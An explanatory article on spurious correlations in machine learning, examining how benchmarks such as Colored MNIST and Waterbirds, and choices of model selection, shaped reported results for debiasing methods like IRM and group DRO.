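# How a few toy spurious-correlation datasets shaped conclusions about debiasing methods

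## Spurious correlations and how debiasing methods are scored

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the correct answer that holds in the training data but not in general. For example, most photos of cows show grass and most photos of camels show sand, so a classifier that relies only on the ground can do well on them but will label a cow in a desert as a camel. A debiasing method is any change to the training procedure or data meant to reduce this reliance. Researchers have proposed many such methods since 2019 and compared them mostly on a handful of small or artificial datasets.

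Three of these datasets come up often. Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits tinted so that color correlates with the label. Waterbirds contains photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of water or land. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, and the usual task is to recognize blond hair when nearly all the blond people in the training set are women.

Machine learning researchers use "spurious" more loosely than statisticians, who use it for a correlation without a causal link. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the field's papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it failed on new data, because a human would not use it, or because using it could do harm. All four objections apply to one of the paper's examples, a pneumonia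 classifier that had learned to detect the metal token that technicians place in the corner of a chest X-ray, in a position that varied by hospital. The standard datasets avoid this disagreement because their builders decide in advance which feature, the spurious attribute, should not count.

The same problem is also called shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect (after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic). Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that researchers mostly cite others who use the same name for it.

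### A worked example

A hypothetical training set contains 10,000 photographs, half of cows and half of camels, with every animal on either grass or sand. In 95% of the photographs, the animal is a cow on grass or a camel on sand. One classifier uses only the ground, labeling grass as cow and sand as camel. A second uses only the animal and is right 93% of the time on either type of ground, because some of the photographs are blurred.

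| Group | Training images | Accuracy using the ground | Accuracy using the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 4,750 | 100% | 93% |
| Camel on sand | 4,750 | 100% | 93% |
| Cow on sand | 250 | 0% | 93% |
| Camel on grass | 250 | 0% | 93% |
| Average over all images | 10,000 | 95% | 93% |

On average accuracy the ground classifier wins. It is also wrong about every cow on sand and every camel on grass.

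Each of the first four rows is a group *g* = (*y*, *a*), the set of all examples with the same label *y* and the same value *a* of the spurious attribute. Two labels and two kinds of ground make four groups. The two large ones are called the majority groups, and the two small ones are called the minority groups.

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It looks for the model *f* with the lowest average loss over the *n* training examples, where the loss ℓ measures how wrong one prediction is:

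$$\hat{f}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

That average is an estimate of the average risk, the expected loss on fresh data of the same kind. The average risk is a weighted sum over groups, with each group's expected loss counting in proportion to its share of the data, *p*:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \sum_{g} p_g R_g(f), \qquad R_g(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\,\ell(f(x), y)$$

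Worst-group risk ignores the shares and takes the maximum:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_{g} R_g(f)$$

With a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the ground classifier has an average risk of 0.475 × 0 + 0.475 × 0 + 0.025 × 1 + 0.025 × 1 = 0.05 and a worst-group risk of 1. Worst-group accuracy, the main score in most work on debiasing, is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. Under this loss, it equals one minus the worst-group risk.

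*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) takes the maximum over groups so that a model will do well under any mixture of them, because the mixture it will face in use is unknown. Expected loss is linear in the group shares, so the worst mixture is always one made up of a single group. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the lowest accuracy a model can have under any mixture. The ground classifier, for example, scores 95% on the original mixture, 50% if all four groups are the same size, 5% if the proportions reverse, and 0% if every image shows a cow on sand.

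Real networks have a smaller gap between average and worst-group accuracy than the invented classifier, but the gap is still large. Sagawa and Hashimoto's team trained standard ERM networks that reached 97.3% average accuracy and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and 94.8% and 41.1% on CelebA.

### Why ordinary training uses the background

A spurious attribute can improve predictions when new data resemble the training data. If a photograph is too blurred to show the animal, the background is the best remaining evidence, so a classifier that uses both does better than one that uses the animal alone. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) includes a proof that some reliance on the spurious feature can lower test loss on data from the training distribution. In such cases ERM is correctly minimizing its objective, and the fault lies in the objective.

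This explanation does not cover Waterbirds or CelebA. In those datasets the bird or the hair fully determines the label, so a perfect classifier doesn't need the background or the person's gender. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, asked why models still learn to rely on the shortcut in such cases, and reproduced the failure in a linear model. They generated 1,000 training points with 300 inputs each. One input gave the label exactly. Another, the shortcut, agreed with the label 90% of the time but was ten times larger in scale. The remaining 298 were noise. The trained model classified every training point correctly, but on test data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, it got fewer than 40% right, which is worse than guessing.

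The model had memorized the exceptions in the training set by fitting their noise. Gradient training on the usual loss tends toward the solution that separates all the training points with the smallest weights, and combining a shortcut feature that has large values with a little memorized noise requires smaller weights than using the true feature.

In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) give a similar account of larger networks, in which training favors whichever solution leaves fewer examples to memorize. In the cow and camel example, a network that uses the ground must memorize 500 exceptions, while one that uses the animal must memorize 700 blurred photographs. In their CelebA experiments, which gave every group equal weight in training, worst-group error was 25.6% for the smallest network and over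 60% for the largest, even though the largest had a lower average error.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) give a proof for one simple case in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They study a two-layer network trained on data where the true label depends on a combination of two inputs, while a third input alone matches the label most of the time. The network learns the third input first, at an exponential rate, and this suppresses learning of the other two. Accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority, as it does for the invented ground classifier. The theorem makes the strong assumption that the minority's share shrinks toward zero as the number of inputs grows. For a fixed share, the paper has only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the true signal without forgetting the spurious one.

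The amount of training data also affects which rule a model learns. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total is the length of the rule plus, for every example, the bits needed to correct the rule's predictions. Suppose all the photographs are sharp, and the rule for animals takes 10,000 bits more to write down than the rule for grounds (a made-up figure). Knowing only the ground leaves an uncertainty of about 0.286 bits per photograph, the entropy of a 95–5 split. The animal rule gives a shorter total description only after roughly 35,000 photographs, so a learner with 10,000 would choose the ground rule.

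But more data does not always help, because with enough examples it can also become worthwhile to learn complicated cues that are specific to the training sources and fail elsewhere. On a variant of Colored MNIST, Marty's team found that networks switched between features much as the theory predicts. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images and CelebA has 162,770, so the theory gives no reason to expect the same balance between true and spurious features in both.

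### Where group labels enter

Group labels record which group each example belongs to. They cost money because somebody has to mark the ground in each photograph. Computing worst-group accuracy on a test set always requires them. A debiasing method may also use them in training, for instance to give the 500 exceptions more weight or to discard most of the other 9,500 photographs. Researchers may also use them for model selection, in which they compare candidate models on a held-out validation set to choose hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and decide when to stop training.

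Model selection alone can decide the result. Suppose one method, run with two different settings, produces both of the classifiers in the table, and the validation set has the same 95–5 split as the training set. A researcher without group labels sees 95% against 93%, keeps the ground classifier, and ends up with a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A researcher with group labels in the validation set keeps the other classifier and reports 93%, even though both researchers ran the same training without group labels.

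The effect is smaller in real experiments but still large. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared seven methods, including ERM, on four datasets. Selecting models by average instead of worst-group validation accuracy lowered the methods' worst-group accuracy by 10.4 to 24.4 points. With worst-group selection, the best and worst methods differed by 10.9 points, so model selection mattered about as much as the choice of method, or more. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) had already warned that readers may credit an algorithm with a gain that came from tuning, and argued that a method without a rule for selecting models is incomplete.

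A claim that a method works "without group labels" is ambiguous, and often refers only to training. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) states that every method in its comparison used group labels to choose the final model, including those that trained without them. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) classifies one of its eight baselines as using group labels in training, four as using them only in validation, and three as using none.

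Only results from the last category are relevant to someone who has no group labels. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports one such result, for a method that slightly perturbs the inputs of a trained model and identifies the exceptions by which predictions flip. Rebalancing the training data with the detected examples raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when rebalancing with the true group labels.

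Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, suggest selecting the model with the best accuracy on its worst class, which requires only the ordinary labels. They found this surprisingly effective. But it would fail on the cows and camels, because the ground classifier gets 95% of each animal right and would still be selected.

Even with group labels for validation, accuracy on the minority groups is hard to measure if those groups are tiny. A validation set of 200 photographs with the 95–5 split contains five cows on sand, so a single mistake moves that group's accuracy by 20 points. Delzer and Bender tested methods under shortages of this kind and concluded that model selection became unreliable. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), a paper on learning for many groups at once, even advises that with little validation data, tuning by overall loss is often safer than tuning by worst-group loss.

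### What a ranking is for

A benchmark is a dataset together with the score that ranks methods on it. A hospital team with a chest X-ray classifier may have time to try only one debiasing method. They want a benchmark whose ranking carries over to their task, so if method A beats method B on photographs of birds, A should also be more likely to work well on X-rays. Knowing that a method scores 86% on birds doesn't directly help them.

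*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) distinguishes two steps in generalizing from a benchmark result. The first, from the test images to further images of the same kind, is ordinary statistics and needs a large enough random sample that nobody used to build the models. The second, from one benchmark to another, needs evidence that results hold up across related tasks, data and scores. More test images from the first benchmark cannot provide that evidence.

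The second step can work. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, the best-known image classification benchmark, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) also finds that rankings of algorithms largely carry over from randomly generated prediction tasks to clinically meaningful ones. It finds the same across two datasets, though two is too few to settle much.

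Kendall's tau is one measure of such agreement, and *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for tables that contain text, uses it to compare rankings. A ranking flip occurs when one method beats another on the first benchmark and loses to it on the second. Tau is one minus twice the share of method pairs that flip. Five methods make ten pairs, so if three pairs flip, tau is 0.4.

Rankings of debiasing methods are less likely to carry over to new data than rankings of general-purpose image models, because many debiasing methods rely on a specific assumption about how the spurious attribute works. LaBonte and Muthukumar give two popular examples. Just Train Twice relies on the network learning the spurious feature faster than the true one. Deep Feature Reweighting relies on the network learning both features and only weighting them badly in the final layer. A dataset where only one of these assumptions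 holds will favor the method that relies on it. For the ranking to carry over from the birds to the hospital, the X-rays would have to resemble the birds in ways that matter to the methods, such as how rare the exceptions are, how much harder the true feature is to learn, and whether the spurious attribute adds information or is merely easier to use. The hospital would also need group labels for the same parts of its data.

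Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one such benchmark do poorly on another, and advised practitioners to rely on the benchmark most similar to their own problem. By that standard, Colored MNIST is unusual among the seven datasets that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz collected, because it is the only one in which the true relation between image and label changes from one data source to another. In the other six, probably only the appearance of the images changes.

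## Colored MNIST and invariant risk minimization

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Colored MNIST to test a new training method, also called invariant risk minimization (IRM). In this dataset, the relation between color and label changes by design from one source of data to another. The paper proves that IRM works for certain linear models, given enough sources of data, but it has no such proof for neural networks and uses Colored MNIST as evidence for the nonlinear case.

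IRM needs training data from at least two environments, such as photographs from two countries. The data need to record each image's environment but not its spurious attribute. If 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in the other, the link between cows and grass varies, and it may disappear in a third. The shape of a cow should predict the label equally well in every country.

### Building the dataset

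The recipe starts from MNIST, a standard collection of grayscale handwritten digits.

1. Give digits 0 to 4 the provisional label 0, and digits 5 to 9 the provisional label 1.
2. Flip each provisional label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
3. Copy the final label as a color code, then flip the code with a probability that depends on the environment: 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.
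4. Color the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

A classifier that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy in any environment. Even if it reads every digit perfectly, it can recover only the provisional label, and step 2 flips 25% of those labels at random, regardless of the digit's shape. Color matches the final label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, for an average of 85%, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

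| Which features match the final label | Training environments, averaged | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and color | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Color only | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Shape only | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 22.5% |

When the two features disagree in training, color is right almost twice as often as shape. The most accurate rule on the training data is therefore to follow color every time, which gives 85% accuracy in training and 10% on the test set. Unlike the background in Waterbirds, color adds information about the label, so more data from the same two environments would not change the result.

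Group labels would make the problem easy, because the test environment contains the same four groups as the training data in different proportions. A researcher who knew the colors could weight the groups equally, so that color carried no information about the label and shape was the best remaining feature. IRM is for researchers who know only which environment each image came from.

### The objective and its practical version

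A classifier that sees only color should give a red image about an 80% chance of having label 1 in the first training environment and about a 90% chance in the second, so no single color-only classifier is best in both. A classifier that sees only shape should be 75% confident in both environments, so the same classifier can be best in each.

IRM turns this difference into a constraint. It divides a model into a representation Φ, which converts an image into features, and a classifier *w*, which converts the features into a prediction. With *R^e* for the average loss in environment *e*, the objective is:

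$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

The sum is the ordinary training loss. The constraint requires the same *w* to be the best possible classifier on those features in every training environment, which rules out features that include color.

Each constraint contains an optimization problem of its own, which makes the objective very hard to solve for a neural network. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed an approximation called IRMv1. It fixes the classifier at the number 1, lets Φ produce the whole prediction, and replaces the constraint with a penalty:

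$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

The gradient measures how the loss in one environment changes when every model output is multiplied by a number slightly above or below 1. If this rescaling would lower the loss, the model is too confident or too cautious for that environment, and the penalty is positive. The penalty is zero when rescaling would not lower the loss in any environment. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary loss, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

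A small calculation shows why λ has to be large. With labels of −1 and +1 and half the squared error as the loss, the best output for a red image is 0.6 in the first training environment and 0.8 in the second. A color predictor might therefore output the average, 0.7, for red and −0.7 for green. Its gradients in the two environments are +0.07 and −0.07, so its penalty terms total 0.0098, and its losses total 0.51. A shape predictor with outputs of 0.5 and −0.5 has no penalty, but its losses total 0.75. The color predictor therefore has the lower IRMv1 objective until λ passes about 24.

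### The original result and how it was tuned

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks and averaged their results over ten runs. They also trained an ERM network on grayscale images, so it could not use color.

| Model | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
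| Best possible without color | 75% | 75% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% |

ERM's training accuracy of 87.4% is higher than the 85% achievable from color alone, so the network had probably also memorized some of the label noise. IRM's accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's in training and about 50 points higher on the test.

The paper acknowledges that Colored MNIST cannot show whether IRM is better than some older methods. One of these is conditional domain adaptation, which makes the model's outputs for each label similar across environments. It could in principle solve the task equally well because the mix of digits and labels is the same in every environment, which need not be true in other datasets.

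The choice of hyperparameters is a more serious problem. In the published code, λ stays at 1 for the first 190 training steps and then jumps to about 91,257. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) report in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the IRM team drew settings at random, with the later value of λ between 100 and 1,000,000, and kept the network with the highest minimum accuracy across the training and test environments. The team set ERM's hyperparameters arbitrarily.

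So the 66.9% comes from a model selected partly for its test accuracy. Selecting a model using only the training environments would have been difficult because the most accurate models there use color. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment 100 times with random settings from the same ranges, using squared loss. IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM across those runs, so its advantage did not depend on one lucky setting. But the network that best minimized the training objective had a higher test loss than a predictor that outputs zero for every image.

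Other methods can succeed with the settings tuned for IRM. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, kept the network and the λ schedule and replaced only the penalty. IRM scored 65.6% in their rerun. V-REx, which penalizes differences in loss between environments, scored 67.2%, and Fishr, which penalizes differences in gradient variance, scored 71.2%. They also tested the models on grayscale digits, where ERM reached 71.0% and IRM 66.1%. This suggests the ERM network had learned the shapes quite well but gave more weight to color when color was present.

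### When IRMv1 misses the invariant predictor

Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits. The label *Y* is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The shape bit *X*₁ disagrees with the label with probability α, which is the same in every environment, and the color bit *X*₂ disagrees with probability β, which varies. The original dataset has α = 0.25, with β = 0.2 in one training environment and 0.1 in the other. In this setting, IRM and the limit of IRMv1 for very large λ give the same predictor, which uses only shape.

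They then made shape the better feature in training, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.2 and 0.25. This ought to be an easier problem, but here IRMv1 goes wrong. Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, supplied a short derivation that explains why. Take a predictor *w*₁*X*₁ + *w*₂*X*₂ with squared loss, and write *a* = 1 − 2α and *b* = 1 − 2β for the correlations of shape and color with the label. The penalty is zero if, in every environment:

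$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2 w_1 w_2\, a b = w_1 a + w_2 b$$

Only *b* differs between environments. Subtracting the equation for one environment from the equation for the other leaves 2*aw*₁*w*₂ = *w*₂, which has two kinds of solution. One is *w*₂ = 0, which ignores color as intended. The other is:

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4a^2}}$$

These extra solutions use color and still have no penalty. They exist only if *a*² is greater than ½, which for a useful shape feature means label noise below about 14.6%. Colored MNIST has 25% noise, so it doesn't have these solutions, but a version with 10% noise would have them under squared loss. For the logistic loss, which is more common in classification, the threshold is about 7.7%.

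At α = 0.1, a solution that uses color has a lower training loss than the shape predictor, so IRMv1 with a very large λ selects it. In a test environment where color disagrees with the label 90% of the time, the selected solution has a loss of 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the shape predictor. Adding training environments does not help if color disagrees with the label less than 28% of the time in all of them. The full IRM objective finds the shape predictor, so the failure in this example comes from IRMv1's approximation of that objective.

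The harm here is to the predictors' confidence. All three give the same yes-or-no answers because each weights shape more than color, so a benchmark that scored only accuracy would rank them equal.

Real networks showed a weaker version of the problem. With 10% label noise and the original architecture, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, although in theory IRMv1 should do worse. Kamath and colleagues then swapped the roles of the features, so that color had the stable relation to the label and the digit had the varying one. The swap makes no difference in the two-bit model, where both bits are equally easy to read, but a network reads color much more easily than shape. IRMv1 failed most clearly after the swap, in a network that processed color and shape in separate branches before combining them. In the original dataset the spurious feature is also the easier one, so results from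 it may not hold when the stable feature is easier.

Kamath and colleagues also identified a difficulty with finite data. In a real sample, the correlation between shape and label will differ slightly between environments by chance. If λ is extremely large, even these differences rule out every predictor except the one that outputs zero for everything. So λ must be large enough to exclude color but small enough to allow for sampling error. They knew of no principled way to choose it.

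### DomainBed and its three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on the IRM paper, made model selection central to their own comparison. Their software, DomainBed, ran nine algorithms on seven datasets, with 20 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm and test environment. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in all. They then selected models by three rules:

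- **Training-domain validation** holds out part of each training environment, pools those parts and selects the model that is most accurate on them. It assumes that the test data will resemble the training data.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** trains with one training environment missing, measures accuracy on the missing one, and repeats this for each. The settings with the best average win, and a new model is trained with them on all the training environments.
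- **Test-domain validation** selects the model that is most accurate on held-out data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark. They limited it to one look per hyperparameter setting, with no early stopping.

| Selection rule | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | ERM, average of seven datasets | IRM, average of seven datasets |
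|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test-domain validation | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

These Colored MNIST scores are not comparable with the 17.1% and 66.9% in the original paper, because DomainBed tests on each of the three environments in turn and averages the results. When the environment with reversed colors is among the training data, color is of little use overall, and ERM can get close to 75% from shape. When that environment is the test, a classifier that relies on color gets about 10%. The average of 75%, 75% and 10% is 53.3%. Under the first rule, all nine algorithms scored between 51.5% and 52.0%, so IRM no longer had an advantage.

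Under the second rule, IRM led by 2.1 points, but both methods scored well below chance. This rule suits IRM badly when there are only two training environments, because leaving one out means that each trial model trains on a single environment, and the penalty has no second environment to compare it with.

On Colored MNIST, IRM clearly beat ERM only under the third rule, which allows access to the test environment, and the margin was 11.7 points. That result accounts for IRM's small lead in the overall average under this rule, since ERM is 1.8 points ahead on the other six datasets. In later DomainBed results that Ramé and colleagues report for the same rule, IRM still wins on Colored MNIST, by 67.7% to 57.8%, but trails ERM in the overall average, 66.9% to 68.7%.

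No algorithm beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the rules. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed ERM's strength partly to larger networks, data augmentation and careful tuning, which might also help competing methods, and they did not claim that those methods could never do better. A reader of the 2019 table would have expected a large advantage for IRM, but it appeared only on the dataset designed for IRM, under a rule that nobody can follow when the test environment is unknown.

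### What a toy can establish

Colored MNIST is best defended as a test of possibility. The IRM paper needed to show that a penalty computed from two environments, without any color labels, could make a neural network rely on shape instead of color, and one example is enough to show that. Tuning on the test environment weakens the example less than it might seem, because DomainBed let ERM and IRM each check test accuracy 20 times, and IRM still scored far higher. Some of the IRM networks had largely stopped relying on color, but there was no way to identify them from the training data.

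Researchers can also use a toy dataset to check explanations, because they know the right answer. Ramé and colleagues used Colored MNIST to confirm that when their penalty switched on, the losses in the two training environments moved together, training accuracy fell and test accuracy rose. They call the dataset a proof of concept and warn that success on it does not ensure success on real data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz likewise describe synthetic datasets as helpful tools.

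I find this defense convincing for the claim that IRM can work, but it does not justify ranking methods by their Colored MNIST scores.

That use needs evidence that the same conditions hold elsewhere, and several of them are unusual: the spurious attribute is the easier feature, a quarter of the labels are noise, and the correlation reverses completely at test time. The evaluation rules are also artificial. DomainBed turns off data augmentation for this dataset because anyone who knew that color was spurious could convert the images to grayscale and reach 73.0% accuracy.

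### Other datasets with the same name

Small changes to the recipe can produce a different task. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, added a blue channel that is either on or off. They flipped 25% of the labels when blue is off and 75% when it is on, so blue reverses the relationship between digit and label. The share of blue images varies between environments. A model that uses shape and blue together can reach 75% accuracy in every environment, while one that uses shape alone can fall to 25%. In their experiments, IRM's accuracy in its worst environment dropped from 59.2% on the original dataset to 43.0% on the extended one, which is far above ERM's 17.6% but worse than guessing. Their own method, which penalizes differences between the environments' gradients, scored 59.4%.

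In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues used only the digits 5, 6 and 9, added no label noise and drew 12 colors at random. Each digit had two colors in training. One test set had new colors, and another gave each digit the training colors of a different digit. To compare with IRM, they kept two of the digits, divided the training data into environments in two different ways and ran the original IRM code. IRM did no better than ERM with either division.

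The researchers had expected IRM to apply, at least in theory, but its failure is unsurprising given the dataset's design. Each color in the training data appeared with only one digit, so color predicted the label perfectly in every environment. A classifier that uses only color therefore satisfies IRM's constraint, and the training data contain no evidence against it.

Galstyan and colleagues also had trouble with model selection for their own method. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on images with familiar colors scored 100% on those images but 34.31% on images with swapped colors. When they instead selected a checkpoint using images with new colors, it scored about 96% on all three sets. They found no reliable way to identify that checkpoint without images in new colors.

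A more recent version has five classes of two digits each, and each class usually appears in a particular color. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, ERM averages 20.1% on this version, about the same as guessing, and gets 0.0% on the worst group. The debiasing methods average between 88.4% and 90.9%. No model that ignores color can average more than 75% on the 2019 dataset, so a score of 90% on the five-class version doesn't show an improvement over IRM's 66.9%.

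## Waterbirds and group distributionally robust optimization

Waterbirds uses photographs instead of tinted digits and has no deliberate label noise. Sagawa and colleagues built it to test group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), a training method that minimizes the loss on whichever group is doing worst. Unlike IRM, group DRO needs a group label for every training image. It beat ordinary training by a wide margin in the original experiments, but by much less in later papers.

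### The images and the four groups

The birds come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, which includes a mask of the bird's pixels for each photograph. Sagawa's team used the masks to cut out the birds and paste them onto scenes from the Places collection. They labeled seabirds (such as gulls and puffins) and waterfowl (such as mallards and grebes) as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

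In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background:

| Group | Training images | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |
| All groups | 4,795 | 100% |

Waterbirds on land are rare both because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one and because most waterbirds appear on water. The matching table in Idrissi and colleagues' paper swaps "land" and "water" in the names of both the birds and the backgrounds.

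Unlike the training set, the validation and test sets place half of each kind of bird on each background. If the validation set had the training set's proportions, only about 14 of its 1,199 images would show a waterbird on land, too few to measure accuracy on that group reliably. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledged that a real validation set would usually be as skewed as the training set. Model selection is therefore easier on Waterbirds than in most applications.

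### How group DRO works

ERM minimizes the average loss over all training examples, of which the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2%. Group DRO instead minimizes the worst-group risk, which it estimates as the highest average training loss of any group.

An earlier algorithm simply trained on the worst group at each step, which Sagawa's team found unstable in some settings. Their version shifts attention between groups gradually:

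1. Give every group the same weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Measure the current loss on training examples from a group.
3. Multiply that group's weight by the exponential of its loss times a step size η, so that groups with high losses gain the most.
4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
5. Update the network, counting each group's loss in proportion to its weight, and return to step 2.

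If one round covers all the groups, with *L_g* for the loss of group *g*, steps 3 and 4 amount to:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_h\, e^{\eta L_h}}$$

Suppose the losses are 0.1 for landbirds on land, 0.2 for waterbirds on water, 0.8 for landbirds on water and 1.5 for waterbirds on land. With a step size η of 1, one round raises the weight of waterbirds on land from a quarter to about a half and lowers that of landbirds on land from a quarter to about an eighth. Step sizes in practice are much smaller (Idrissi's team used 0.1), so the shift takes many rounds. Once the network has improved enough on waterbirds on land that another group has the highest loss, weight starts to move to that group.

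The weights carry over from one batch of images to the next, which matters when a group is rare. About one in five random batches of 128 training images contains no waterbird on land. As *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) points out, a version that computes new weights from each batch alone will favor the worst group present, which may not be the worst group overall.

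Sagawa and colleagues proved that their algorithm converges when the loss is a convex function of the model's parameters. Neural networks do not meet that condition, but the algorithm was stable in their experiments and took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

### Why it needs strong regularization

The experiments used ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on ImageNet and large enough to fit every training image in Waterbirds. Once the loss on every image is close to zero, so is the average loss of every group, including the largest. The network has then minimized both the ERM and the group DRO objectives, even if it has only memorized the 56 waterbirds on land. The group weights also have little effect by then, because a large weight times a gradient of almost zero is still almost zero.

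With default settings, group DRO and ERM both reached 41.1% worst-group accuracy on CelebA. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, group DRO reached 66.4% and ERM 65.7%. Waterbirds fits the explanation less well. Both methods classified every training image correctly, yet group DRO scored 76.9% on the worst test group and ERM 60.0%. The paper describes the two methods as performing similarly in this setting, despite the 16.9-point difference. The difference may arise because many networks fit the training data perfectly, and the group weights affect which of them training reaches before the losses vanish.

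Regularization is any restriction that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Sagawa's team used two kinds. The first was an ℓ2 penalty, also called weight decay, which adds λ times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. They raised λ on Waterbirds from the usual 0.0001 to 1. The second was early stopping, which ended training after one epoch (one pass through the training data) instead of 300.

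Under the strong penalty, the networks could not fit all the training images. ERM fit the rare groups poorly, and its worst-group training accuracy fell to 35.7%, while group DRO's stayed at 97.5%. Worst-group test accuracy was 21.3% for ERM and 84.6% for group DRO. With early stopping instead, it was 6.7% for ERM and 86.0% for group DRO.

Accuracy on small groups tends to be lower on new images than on training images, so Sagawa's team also tried adding *C*/√*n_g* to each group's loss, where *n_g* is the group's number of training images. With *C* = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. Under the strong penalty, this group adjustment raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered its average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

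### How far the ERM baseline moves

When both methods used the same regularization, group DRO beat ERM by 63.3 points under the strong penalty and 79.3 under early stopping. These gaps exaggerate the benefit, because nobody who cared about worst-group accuracy would choose an ERM model that scores 6.7%. Sagawa and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison, choosing the best penalty and stopping point for each method by worst-group accuracy on the validation set. ERM then scored 63.7% and group DRO 91.4%, a gain of 27.7 points.

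Later papers retrained both methods. Idrissi and colleagues searched widely for good settings, and Yang and colleagues searched a narrower range. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, both from 2026, each included a Waterbirds experiment.

| Source | ERM | Group DRO | Difference | Training and tuning | Basis for choosing the model |
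|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, default penalty | 60.0% | 76.9% | 16.9 | 300 epochs; learning rate tuned for ERM and reused for group DRO | End of training |
| Sagawa and colleagues, strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 63.3 | Penalty 10,000 times the default | End of training |
| Sagawa and colleagues, early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 79.3 | One epoch | End of training |
| Sagawa and colleagues, search | 63.7% | 91.4% | 27.7 | Three penalties; also group adjustments for group DRO | Worst-group validation accuracy |
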